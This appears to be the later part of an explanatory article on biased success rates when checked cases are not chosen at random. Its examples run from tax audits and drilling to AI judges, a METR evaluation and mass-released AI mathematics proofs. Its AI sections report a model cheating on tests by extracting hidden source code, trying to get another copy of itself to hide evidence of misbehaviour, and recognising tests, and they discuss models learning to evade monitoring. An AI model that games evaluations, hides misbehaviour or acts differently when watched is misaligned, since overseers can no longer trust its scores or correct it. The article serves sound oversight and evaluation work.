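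Calls from residents can weaken the loop, since people can report a crime whether or not a patrol is nearby. If reports make up half the data and match the true crime rates, the formula from Ensign and colleagues gives the busier Oakland district about 60 percent of patrols, close to the correct 57 percent. But reports may not match the true rates, because communities differ in how much they trust the police.

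Ensign and colleagues also propose discarding more of the records from places that patrols visit more often. If the patrol goes to A on 90 percent of days and to B on the rest, the department ignores 90 percent of the incidents found in A and 10 percent of those found in B. Over 100 days in the example, the patrol would find about 45 incidents in A and 5 in B, and the department would keep about 4.5 from each. Inverse-probability weighting would give the same balance without discarding anything, but a department can filter records even if it can't change the software that uses them. With this filter, PredPol's predictions in the simulations varied around the correct ratio, although they remained noisy.

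The correction works only if every district has a known chance of a visit. With many districts, those chances become small, which Ensign and colleagues expect to cause technical difficulties. The correction also assumes that patrols find the same share of crime everywhere. If officers search harder in A than in B, the filtered records will still overstate A's crime relative to B's.

### Biased averages without any retraining

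Results can be biased even if nobody retrains a model, because early results affect how much more data people collect. Suppose the mining company compares two zones, and half the blocks in each hold ore. It drills one hole in each zone, then a third in whichever zone did better, tossing a coin if they tied. The table shows zone A's expected hit rate after all three holes.

| First hole in A | First hole in B | Expected hit rate in A |
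|---|---|---|
| Ore | Ore | 87.5% |
| Ore | No ore | 75% |
| No ore | Ore | 0% |
| No ore | No ore | 12.5% |

The four cases are equally likely, so A's hit rate averages about 44 percent, below the true 50 percent. The same is true of B. A zone that starts with a lucky result is more likely to get another hole, which tends to pull its average back down, but a zone that starts with an unlucky one often gets no second hole, so its average stays too low. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that this downward bias occurs under fairly natural conditions. In their example, a clinical trial collects more data on treatments that look promising early, so the average results understate each treatment's true effect.

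By contrast, the estimate is too high in the earlier example of an evaluator who stops checking when the first answers are correct. The company's figure would also be too high if the company reported only the zone that looked better at the end. That zone's hit rate averages 69 percent because of the optimizer's curse.

The company can avoid the bias by fixing the number of holes in each zone before drilling. If it wants to use earlier results to place the third hole, it can give each zone a known chance of getting that hole and weight the results accordingly. Nie and colleagues propose a statistical correction, which reduced the bias in their experiments.

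### One sample of tax audits for two purposes

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has avoided this kind of loop by running two sets of audits. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes how the IRS's National Research Program audits a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year. The IRS uses these audits to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay, and to train a formula that scores returns for risk. It selects other audits partly by that score, to recover unpaid tax, and does not use their results to estimate the tax gap or train the formula.

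This separation protects the estimate, but the random audits often burden people who have done nothing wrong. Between 2006 and 2014, about half of them found less than $200 in extra tax. By 2022 the number of random audits had been falling for some years, and the programme faced pressure to do even fewer.

Henderson and colleagues, who included IRS staff, tested whether one set of audits could both raise revenue and provide an estimate of total underreporting. Their method, adaptive bin sampling, follows the same steps each year.

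1. Train a model on earlier audits to predict how much extra tax an audit of each return would find.
2. Audit the returns with the highest predictions. In the best settings, these used 80 percent of the budget, or 480 of 600 audits.
3. Turn the other predictions into positive scores without changing their order. An adjustable setting controls how strongly the scores favour high predictions.
4. Group returns with similar scores into bins, each with at least as many returns as there are audits left.
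5. Give each bin a probability in proportion to its average score, with a minimum so that no bin has almost no chance.
6. For each remaining audit, draw a bin using these probabilities, then draw a return at random from that bin.
7. Estimate the total. Each return from step 2 counts once, and each return drawn by lottery counts in inverse proportion to its selection probability. Then add all the results to the training data.

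For example, 120 audits might remain for 10,800 returns in three bins.

| Predicted risk | Returns | Chance per draw | Expected audits | Returns each audit represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8,000 | 10% | 12 | 667 |
| Middle | 2,000 | 30% | 36 | 56 |
| High | 800 | 60% | 72 | 11 |

The estimate is unbiased, but it depends heavily on the 12 low-risk audits. If one of them finds $10,000 in unpaid tax, the estimated total rises by about $6.7 million.

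Henderson and colleagues tested the method by simulation, treating the real random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population. Each year, a method could choose 600 of more than 10,000 returns, and it received the results a year late. The choices in the first two years were random. The researchers repeated the simulation on 20 different subsets of the data.

In the table, revenue is the total for all nine years. Bias is the average error as a percentage of the true figure, ignoring its sign. Spread is the standard deviation of the estimates, and total error (the root mean squared error) combines bias and spread.

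| How the audits were chosen and the total estimated | Revenue | Bias | Spread | Total error | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions (greedy), model estimate | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 21.5% | 36.5% |
| 10% random, model estimate | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 10.5% | 38.3% |
| 10% random, estimate from those audits only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 40.8% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bins, favouring revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 34.2% | 37.6% |
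| Adaptive bins, favouring precision | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 26.8% | 38.3% |
| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 13.1% | 53.1% |

(The total error in the last row should not be smaller than the spread, so one of those figures is probably slightly wrong.)

Greedy selection raised the most money, although the confidence intervals for revenue overlapped for every method except fully random selection. Its model estimated total underreporting badly because it had learned mostly from returns it expected to be profitable. Choosing 10 percent of the audits at random reduced the bias in that estimate by more than half and cost about 5 percent of the revenue.

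Adaptive bin sampling almost removed the bias, but its estimates varied so much that its total error was larger than the greedy method's. The partly random method with a model estimate had the smallest total error. Henderson and colleagues argue that many public agencies can't accept an estimate without a guarantee against bias, even if it is more precise. This is reasonable for an official figure, because a persistent bias doesn't average out over the years and is hard to detect without random audits. But someone who needs the best guess for a single year might prefer the biased estimate.

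The fairest comparison for adaptive bin sampling is with other estimates designed to be unbiased. When 20 percent of the audits were chosen at random and only those counted towards the estimate, the spread was 29.9 percent and revenue was $38.7 million. The more precise version of adaptive bin sampling had a smaller spread and higher revenue. Raising the random share to 40 percent reduced the spread to 20.6 percent, but also reduced revenue to $33.1 million.

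Greedy selection may have done well partly because the model's predictions were poor enough that it chose a fairly varied set of audits. The population also changed from year to year, which exposed the model to new kinds of return. Henderson and colleagues warn that a greedy method might explore too little in a larger population. They found that training only on the random audits reduced revenue by $1.3 million to $6.2 million. Results from targeted audits can therefore help a model find unpaid tax, even though they can't support an unweighted estimate of the total.

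Six hundred audits a year is far fewer than the IRS conducts in its own random sample, and the simulation ignored any effect of audits on people's honesty. Henderson and colleagues reported that the IRS was using this and related research to improve how it selects audits, but that it would not use any model from the study to choose audits directly.

### Drilling to refute a hypothesis

A company can also choose cases to improve its model rather than to find successes. Jef Caers of Stanford favours drilling holes that can refute a hypothesis about the geology. His drilling system changes its planned sites as results arrive.

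Suppose geologists think the ore in a deposit is equally likely to follow a steep fault or lie in a flat layer. At site X, both hypotheses give an 80 percent chance of ore. At site Y, the fault hypothesis gives a 90 percent chance and the layer hypothesis gives 10 percent.

Ore is more likely at site X, but no result there can help the geologists choose between the hypotheses. At Y, the overall chance of ore is 50 percent, but an empty hole would reduce the probability of the fault hypothesis from 50 to 10 percent, and a hit would raise it to 90 percent. A team that believed in the fault and drilled only at sites like X could get a long run of hits and grow more confident without having tested its belief.

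The geologists learn more from the holes at Y, but those holes don't measure how good the model is across the property. The same model would have an expected hit rate of 80 percent at sites like X and 50 percent at sites like Y, so its measured hit rate depends on the mix of sites. Testing only at sites like Y, where the model is least certain, would usually make it look worse than it is.

The company can do both with a weighted lottery that favours the more informative sites but leaves every site some chance. If it keeps retraining the model and wants to measure the latest version's accuracy, it has to freeze that version and drill new holes to test it on.

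### Lending only to people the model accepts

A lender's decisions can also change the people it is trying to predict. A loan can improve or damage someone's credit score, and applicants may change their behaviour to meet a lender's criteria. Researchers call this performative prediction. Earlier work showed that if the changes are mild enough and the lender sees every outcome, repeated retraining settles on a stable model, meaning one that best fits the population that results from using it.

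*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, October 2026) showed that this can fail when the lender sees repayment only for people it accepts. In the paper's simplest example, every applicant would repay, but 90 percent have a low score and 10 percent a high one. The model has one adjustable number, which sets how much a high score counts in someone's favour and how much a low score counts against them.

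If the lender could see every outcome, the best value would be zero, and it would accept everyone. But a lender that starts with any value above zero accepts only the high scorers and sees them all repay. Retraining then raises the value to its maximum. The lender turns away nine out of ten good borrowers and cannot detect the mistake from its own data.

The example is artificial, because the model can't give both groups a high chance of repayment. But nobody in it changes their behaviour, so the missing outcomes are enough to cause the failure.

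Valdrighi and colleagues propose assuming the worst about rejected applicants, within limits. The limits come from assuming that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying. Suppose accepted applicants of a certain kind repay 70 percent of the time, and a rejected applicant differs from them by 0.4 units on the features the lender records. If the chance of repayment can change by at most 15 percentage points per unit, the rejected applicant's chance must be between 64 and 76 percent. The method trains the model using the least favourable value in this range.

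They tested this in a simulation based on US credit-score data, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. The method performed about as well as a lender that could see every outcome, and its model ended closer to the correct stable model than any alternative did. Adding accepted applicants from earlier rounds hardly helped, because those data had the same gap. A doubly robust method went badly wrong, probably because it needs every applicant to have some chance of acceptance, and the lender's strict cut-off gave some applicants none.

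The main weakness is the limit on how fast the chance of repayment can change. The lender can't learn this limit from accepted applicants alone, because rejected applicants might follow a different pattern. To set it, the lender needs expert knowledge or some loans granted at random.

### How much random checking is enough

The methods differ in how much random checking they need.

| Method | Random checking needed |
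|---|---|
| Filtering or weighting patrol records | A known chance of a visit for every district, in every round |
| Partly random audits with a model estimate | No fixed minimum; 10% of audits reduced the bias but did not remove it |
| Adaptive bin sampling | A known chance for every return; the best settings used a lottery for 20% of audits |
| Drilling to refute a hypothesis | None for learning; a known chance for every site for measuring performance |
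| Worst-case training for loans | None if experts can supply a safe limit; otherwise some loans granted at random |
| Doubly robust training for loans | Some chance of acceptance for every applicant |

For the loans, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated the limit from different numbers of random acceptances. Their estimates were deliberately cautious, averaging 0.46 with 200 random loans, 0.29 with 2,000 and 0.21 with 10,000, compared with a true value of 0.15. The 2,000 loans were 2 percent of one round's applicants, and the estimate from them was good enough to leave the model's loss almost unchanged. This may not carry over to real lending, because the estimate relied on an assumption about repayment that was not exactly true even in the simulation.

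As with the drill holes, the number of random checks matters more than their share of the total. In the tax simulation, a 10 percent random share was only 60 audits a year, which explains the 37 percent spread when the estimate used only those audits.

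## AI systems that influence their own checking

AI systems now produce far more answers, code and proofs than people can review, and a system's own output often affects which ones people do review. An automatic grader may select the answers that reach a person, evaluators may discard test runs in which the system broke the rules, or a system may make claims faster than anyone can check them.

### Errors that no reviewer sees

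Many companies use a second AI model, called a judge, to grade an AI assistant's answers, and have people check only the answers that the judge flags as doubtful. Suppose an assistant gives 100,000 answers in a month and 5,000 are wrong.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge and read by people | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Unflagged and unread | 3,000 | 93,000 | 96,000 |
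| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

The reviewers find and correct 2,000 errors, but the judge confidently passed another 3,000 wrong answers, which have reached customers. From the reviewers' count alone, the company might conclude that its assistant had an error rate of 2 percent and that no errors remain. A judge built on a similar model may well have the same blind spots as the assistant.

To estimate how many errors the judge misses, the company can also send reviewers a random 1 percent of the unflagged answers. About 30 of these 960 answers would be wrong. Each represents about 100 errors among all the unflagged answers, so the estimate is 3,000 missed errors, with a 95 percent margin of about 1,050. This adds about a quarter to the reviewers' workload. Like the drill crew, the reviewers should not know which cases were flagged, so the company should mix flagged and unflagged answers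 in one queue.

Without the random share, the company can mistake a change in the flags for a change in quality. Suppose an update makes the assistant sound more certain, so the judge flags only 2,000 answers, 1,000 of them wrong. Reviewers find half as many errors as before, and the assistant seems to have improved, although the total number of errors is still 5,000. The random sample would contain about 40 errors instead of 30. One month of data is too little to distinguish that rise from chance, so the company would need a larger sample or several months of data.

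The image-sharing site Pinterest uses a daily random sample to estimate how much of its content breaks its rules, with separate figures for different categories. Dobi and colleagues describe this in a paper cited in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026). For rare violations, Pinterest uses larger samples and pools several weeks of data. The programme measures content on the site, but the same design would work for an AI system's answers.

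### A slight preference for bad answers

Kawano and colleagues also show that a small amount of selection can spoil an estimate. They study disaggregated evaluation, which reports a system's performance separately for each type of task or user. They used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated their satisfaction with 68,371 responses from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. Because every response has a rating, the researchers could compare their estimates with the true values in 63 categories, one for each combination of model and conversation type.

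People in PRISM saw several responses at a time and chose one. The chosen responses had an average rating of 81.7, and the others averaged 54.1. In deployed systems, complaints and flags often determine which responses people grade. To imitate this kind of bias, the researchers sampled chosen responses at 0.54 times the rate of the others. When they sampled 5 percent of all responses, the correlation between being sampled and the rating had a magnitude of only about 0.029. They then estimated satisfaction as if the sample were random.

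These figures imply that people chose about 40 percent of all responses, which puts the true average rating at about 65. Chosen responses make up only 26 percent of the biased sample, so its average is about 61, nearly 4 points too low.

As with the drill sites the geologists chose, a larger sample only narrows the interval around the wrong value. Suppose the bias is 3.7 points and the ratings have a standard deviation of 30. With 100 ratings, the 95 percent margin of error is 5.9 points, and about 77 percent of the intervals would contain the true average. With 400 ratings, the margin is 2.9 points, and only about 31 percent would. In the simulations by Kawano and colleagues, the bias also persisted as the sample grew, and the intervals contained the true value much less than 95 percent of the time.

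Adding an AI judge's guesses, as in prediction-powered inference, would not remove this bias. The judge the researchers used in another part of the study scored the chosen responses only about 5 points higher than the others, while people rated them about 28 points higher. Correcting with that judge's scores would reduce the bias only from about 3.7 points to about 3.1.

The researchers invented the selection rule, so 0.029 does not describe any company's review queue. They report that the resulting bias is typical of online surveys that people choose to join. A queue of only flagged answers is much more selective than their sample.

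Evaluators can get useful results for small categories if they start from a random sample. Kawano and colleagues drew 10 percent of the responses at random within each category, about 108 per category on average. In one such sample, the intervals from simple weighting were 10.5 points wide on average. A statistical model reduced the average width to 5.6 points. It combined the ratings with the judge's scores and facts about each response, and used results from all categories to steady the estimates for small ones. However, one of those facts was whether the user had chosen the response, a strong hint about satisfaction that many services don't have.

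### Dropping the runs in which a model cheated

Evaluators can also create a model-chosen sample after the test by discarding some results. METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, had to decide whether to discard results when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026).

METR measures a model's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that a task's length is how long a person would need to do it, not how long the model runs. METR runs the model on software tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to its success rate. If a model completed 80 percent of one-hour tasks, 50 percent of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of sixteen-hour tasks, its time horizon would be four hours.

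GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. Its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the runs with cheating.

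| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

If an evaluator drops the runs in which the model cheated, the model's behaviour affects which runs count. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at sixteen-hour tasks. It solves 30 within the rules, fails 20 within the rules, and cheats on the other 50 after getting stuck. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure and 80 percent if it counts as success. If the evaluator drops the 50 runs with cheating, the rate is 30 out of 50, or 60 percent. The time horizon then appears to be longer than sixteen hours, although the model solved fewer than a third of the tasks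 within the rules.

Dropping the runs in which a model cheated gives an accurate result only if, without cheating, the model would have solved the same share of them as it did of the remaining runs. If the model cheats when it is stuck, dropping those runs removes likely failures from the sample, and the result is too high. If it cheats on easy tasks because cheating is quicker, the result is too low. Dropping runs also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that provide the most information, which helps explain why the upper limit is as high as 11,400 hours.

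Counting cheating as failure is a sensible default, because the model then can't raise its score by breaking the rules. But this doesn't measure what the model could have done without cheating, so someone who wants to know whether it is capable of dangerous work should also consider the higher figures, which count cheating as success. The two estimates work like the worst-case bounds described earlier, since the model would have either solved or failed each task if it had not cheated. The bounds are rough because they ignore chance variation and because both count any cheating that METR failed to detect as success.

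An evaluator can sometimes recover the missing outcomes by fixing the bug and running the test again, which isn't possible with a patient or a bail decision. The evaluator should repeat every run of the affected task, not only those with cheating. Suppose runs in the example get stuck at random, and each new run has a 30 percent chance of success. Repeating only the 50 runs with cheating would add about 15 successes and raise the success rate to 45 percent, because the honest failures wouldn't get the same second chance.

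METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. METR based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, so the evidence was not fully independent. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, although METR reports changing no conclusions as a result.

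### Mathematics papers that arrive faster than the checks

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The withdrawn manuscripts are 0.4 percent of the total, but that figure includes only those with errors that were found within a day and were serious enough for withdrawal.

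Many of the results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results have one. If each family has one main result, about 156 of the 372 have a machine-checked proof and about 216 do not.

It is unclear from press reports on the release who chose which results to formalise (translate into Lean), or how. OpenAI promised to add more formal proofs as they become available, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, so the first set may be those that were ready. For an earlier release, the model formalised each argument itself, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. If the model did this again in October,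 which of its results got the strictest check depended partly on which ones it managed to translate into Lean.

The formalised results would contain fewer errors than the rest even if someone had chosen at random which ones to attempt. A faulty proof cannot pass Lean's check unless someone repairs it, so unrepaired proofs stay in the unformalised group. If 37 of the 372 main results were wrong and all the formalised ones were right, the error rate would be 10 percent overall but 17 percent among the 216 unformalised results. *New Math from OpenAI*, by thezvi, reports that the three withdrawn manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs.

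A Lean proof also guarantees only what the code states, so someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the written claim. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study of OpenAI's September proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern how fluids flow. The study, led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, found that the Lean code did not correspond to the written proof. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says the model may have produced two different proofs.

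OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the problems itself, and that OpenAI did not answer a question about this. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve too. Readers could then see how often it succeeds on each type of problem, as well as its best results.

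Outside experts are checking the manuscripts, but they start with the ones in their own fields. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty in number theory and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Experts are likely to find errors in famous results sooner than errors in obscure ones. If they instead checked a random 30 of the 216 unformalised main results and found no errors, they could conclude with 95 percent confidence that no more than about a tenth of the 216 were wrong.

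Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That would have been better for mathematicians who want reliable theorems, but it would not have helped anyone estimate how often the model is wrong, because releasing only verified papers would have excluded almost all the errors.

### Committing to the claims before the draw

In a competition called First Proof, eleven outside mathematicians set a fixed list of ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that in the organisers' own trial, AI systems produced confident-sounding proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review. If a developer could have published just those two, readers would have seen a perfect record. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026)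 covers the company's attempts at all ten problems, so its failures count too.

Experts can check ten proofs, but they cannot check every claim from a system that produces thousands. If the system or its developer has a stake in the score, drawing a fair sample of the claims requires three steps in a fixed order.

1. The developer deposits every claim together with the complete supporting work, as with the sealed predictions described earlier.
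2. An outsider then draws the claims to check by an unpredictable lottery, like the one for drill sites. If the outsider instead checked every tenth claim, a developer who knew this could put all the careful work into those.
3. Reviewers judge the deposited versions. If the developer repairs a proof after the draw, the original still counts as an error.

OpenAI keeps earlier versions of its AI-generated math manuscripts public when it corrects them, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. An outsider could therefore still draw a random sample from the 6 October versions.

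### How much checking deters false claims

Random checks can discourage false claims as well as find them. Let G be what a claimant gains from a false claim that nobody checks, and P the penalty if a check exposes it. As before, π is the probability that someone checks the claim. The average return from a false claim is

(1 − π) × G − π × P

This is negative when π × (G + P) is greater than G. Checking therefore deters a false claim if

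π > G / (G + P)

If the penalty equals the gain, outsiders must check more than half of all claims. If the penalty is nine times the gain, they must check just over 10 percent. If the claimant only has to withdraw a false claim, the penalty is zero, and the claimant loses nothing on average by making false claims, even if outsiders check all of them.

The formula assumes that a check always exposes a false claim. If it does so only half the time, the required probability doubles, from 10 to 20 percent in the second example. In that case, even checking every claim is not enough if the penalty is no larger than the gain. Giving a reward of h for honest admissions of doubt lowers the required probability to (G − h) / (G + P), because a false claim is then worth making only if its expected value exceeds h.

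The claimant can be a company weighing publicity against embarrassment, or a model in training, in which case G and P are the rewards and penalties it receives. Penalties have no effect on a model that has finished training, unless it takes them into account when it acts or developers train it again. Penalties also can't deter honest mistakes, such as a faulty proof that its author believes is correct.

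### How many checks find an error

If a share p of the claims is wrong, k random checks all miss the errors with probability (1 − p)^k, as with the 190 empty drill holes earlier, so

chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If 5 percent of claims are wrong, 60 checks find at least one error with probability 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 percent. If reviewers recognise only half of the errors they see, the probability falls to 78 percent.

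The chance of finding at least one error depends on the number of checks, but how well checking deters each false claim depends on the share of claims checked. With 60 checks among 1,000 claims, each claim has a 6 percent chance of being checked, so the penalty for a false claim has to exceed about 16 times the gain from making it. With 60 checks among 100,000 claims, the penalty has to exceed about 1,700 times the gain. A system that makes more claims therefore weakens deterrence unless the number of checks or the penalty also grows.

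One solution is to void every claim in a batch if a single error is proven. A developer with 5 percent false claims would then have a 95 percent chance of losing the batch, however large it is. But a careful developer with 1 percent honest mistakes would also have a 45 percent chance of losing theirs. A fairer rule would void the batch only if the errors exceeded a number fixed in advance. Neither rule does much about a single false claim among 100,000.

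### Rare failures

Random checks are poor at finding rare failures, as the formula shows.

| Share of outputs that fail | Chance that 60 checks find a failure | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 29,956 |

A system that gives a million answers a day with a failure rate of 0.01 percent fails 100 times a day. If a single failure could be catastrophic, even 30,000 checks without a failure would not be enough evidence of safety.

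Checking risky cases more often can make failures much easier to find. Suppose one output in 100,000 fails, and half of the failures occur among the 1 percent of outputs that a monitor rates as most risky. The failure rate in that group is one in 2,000, so about 6,000 random checks within it have a 95 percent chance of finding a failure, compared with about 300,000 checks across all outputs. The other half of the failures would still be very hard to find. A company therefore needs both targeted and random checks, but it may never be able to run enough random ones to measure a very low rate precisely.

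No number of checks will find a failure that occurs only under conditions the test never includes, such as a particular kind of request.

### Systems that behave differently when checked

All the corrections so far assume that checking a case does not change its outcome. Drilling doesn't change whether ore is present, but testing may change the behaviour of an AI system that can recognise a test. Suppose a system makes errors on 2 percent of tasks when it recognises a test and on 10 percent otherwise. If it recognises every test, 1,000 random test tasks would give an error rate of about 2 percent, with a margin of 0.9 percentage points. That interval is correct for behaviour under test, but the error rate in normal use is five times as high. Weighting can't fix this, because the system recognised every checked case as a test.

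METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was still reassured that the misbehaviour was so visible, because this suggests OpenAI would also detect more serious problems, such as systematic attempts to gain power.

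That argument is reasonable for clumsy misbehaviour, but it relies on the cases that someone caught, much as the company with the judge relied on its flagged answers. METR acknowledges this difficulty and says it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Penalties in training can contribute to this, since a model can avoid a penalty either by behaving well or by hiding its misbehaviour better. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, because such training would pressure the model to hide its intentions there.

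For a system already in use, the best protection is to choose what to check after the work is finished. If an outsider picks a random sample of last week's real conversations, nothing in those conversations could have revealed which ones people would read. Even if the system has information that 1 percent of its work gets checked, it can't limit its good behaviour to that 1 percent.

This works only if the finished record contains enough evidence for a reviewer to recognise the failure and the failure does no serious harm before the review. It also can't replace a test before release, because there is no real use to sample from yet. METR warns that ordinary testing before release can't establish whether a model has merely become better at evading monitoring, and that establishing this would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

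Once a system is in use, a company can compare the system's error rate in tests with its error rate in a random sample of real work of the same kind. If the rate is 2 percent in tests and 6 percent in real work, the system may be recognising the tests, or the real tasks may be harder. To separate these explanations, the company can remove the names and other details from some of the real tasks, run them again in the test environment, and have reviewers grade both versions without knowing which is which.

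## How to judge a reported success rate

Readers usually see a success rate as a single fraction, such as 11 hits in 11 holes. Seven questions help them work out what that fraction can support. It is best to ask the questions in this order, because a bad answer to an early one can make the rest irrelevant.

1. What population is the claim about, and what counts as a success? A hit rate among flagged cases can't support a claim about all cases.
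2. Who chose the checked cases, and with what probabilities? If nobody knows, any correction rests on assumptions.
3. Did anyone check cases where the model predicted nothing? If not, the number of misses is unknown.
4. Did anyone record the predictions before the outcomes were available? If not, the developers could have adjusted the model to fit.
5. What did the comparison method achieve on the same ground? A high hit rate means little where almost any hole would hit.
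6. How many independent cases are there? Ten holes into one ore body are closer to one test than to ten.
7. Who reports the result, and what could they have left out?

### Copper in Chile

*High-Confidence and Efficient Drill Programs for Expansion and Brownfields Exploration*, by Yusufali and Oliveira, reports the Chilean copper results described at the beginning. In the eight-quarter comparison, the new model had predicted 28.2 percent of the high-grade material that drilling found, compared with 16.8 percent for the mine's Kriging model. The 11 successful holes came from a later programme in three zones that the new model had selected.

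The 28.2 percent is a share of the high-grade copper in ground drilled in 2021 and 2022, not of all the high-grade copper in the deposit. The 11 hits come from an even smaller area, three zones where the new model predicted economic copper and the Kriging model predicted waste.

The two tests also define success differently. The comparison scores individual blocks, but a hole in the later programme counted as a hit if it met high-grade copper anywhere along its length, and the holes were 100 to 296 metres long. Suppose a hole passes through five flagged blocks, each with an independent 40 percent chance of being rich. It will meet at least one rich block 92 percent of the time, even though most of the model's block predictions are wrong. (Neighbouring blocks resemble each other, so the real advantage is smaller. The grades in the holes were also more than three times the economic cut-off,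 which is a harder test than just passing it.)

Yusufali and Oliveira do not state who planned the holes in the eight-quarter comparison. If the mine used its Kriging model to place them, the comparison would favour Kriging on sensitivity and the new model on hit rate, as with the two rival models on the second property. The new model's lead in sensitivity would then be an underestimate, but the claim that the two models had equivalent false-positive rates would be weaker. Kriging's predictions can't have determined where every hole went, since more than four-fifths of the high-grade material turned up where Kriging had not predicted it.

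The crews drilled through many blocks that one or both models had rejected, which showed how much high-grade material each model had missed, although the sites were probably not a random sample. The later programme could not detect such misses because it drilled only where the new model predicted copper.

Yusufali and Oliveira call the comparison prospective and blind, but they give no date for the predictions. Their network follows a design published in 2023, after the test period had ended. The design may have been in use earlier. If it was not, this was a test on past data with a strict cut-off for training, which is still useful but lets developers try several versions and favour the best. The paper describes three versions of the method, and its table of results covers only two. One of those missed 82.8 percent of the high-grade material, almost exactly the same share as Kriging.

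The main strength of the eight-quarter comparison is that both models were tested on the same holes. The later programme has no such comparison. The paper's table lists the share of earlier holes that hit high-grade copper only as "Variable". The paper does report that verifying each tonne of copper cost 25 percent less than in the mine's 2020–2021 drilling, which is about a third more copper verified per dollar. That saving is worthwhile but far less dramatic than a perfect score, and the earlier drilling was on different ground.

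The three zones may also have been easier to find than they sound. They lay as little as 10 metres from known mineralization, and an old hole had already reached the edge of one. Yusufali and Oliveira say earlier drilling failed at two of the zones because the holes were badly angled or spaced. Better-angled holes might therefore have found some of this copper without a new model.

How much 11 hits can prove depends heavily on the number of independent cases. An unbroken run of hits sets a lower limit on the true success rate, just as a run of empty holes sets an upper limit. The text also mentions twelve completed holes without explaining the twelfth, so the table includes the possibility that it missed.

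| Unit of counting | Result | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 11 independent holes | 11 of 11 | 71.5% |
| 12 independent holes, one a miss | 11 of 12 | 61.5% |
| 3 independent zones | 3 of 3 | 29.2% |

Holes in the same zone aim at the same body of rock, so they tend to succeed or fail together. The paper's criterion also supports counting by zone, because it defines success as adding at least 240 tonnes of copper per target to the Measured resource, the category for the best-established ore. By that criterion there were three trials. The true precision probably lies between the first and last rows, and it applies only to zones chosen in the same way.

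Both authors work for Stratum AI, the company whose technology the paper tests, and Yusufali is its chief executive. This doesn't make the figures wrong. They published the version that failed to beat Kriging, and they acknowledge that 11 holes are a small sample. But some of their broader claims seem to conflict with their own numbers. They write that the method gains more where the geological records are better, and that the improvement at a gold mine in Kazakhstan, where the data were poorest, was smaller than in Chile. Their summary table gives a fourfold improvement for Kazakhstan and 1.67-fold for Chile. The text and table could both be true if one refers to percentage points and the other to ratios, since a rise from 2 to 8 percent is fourfold but only six points, but they don't explain the difference. The Kazakh drilling was also not perfect, with high-grade gold in 11 of 13 holes.

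Yusufali and Oliveira's weakest claim is that the model's confidence scores correctly separated reliable predictions from uncertain ones. The programme left out the low-confidence zones. If all of those zones also held high-grade copper, the scores would be useless, but the result would still have been 11 out of 11.

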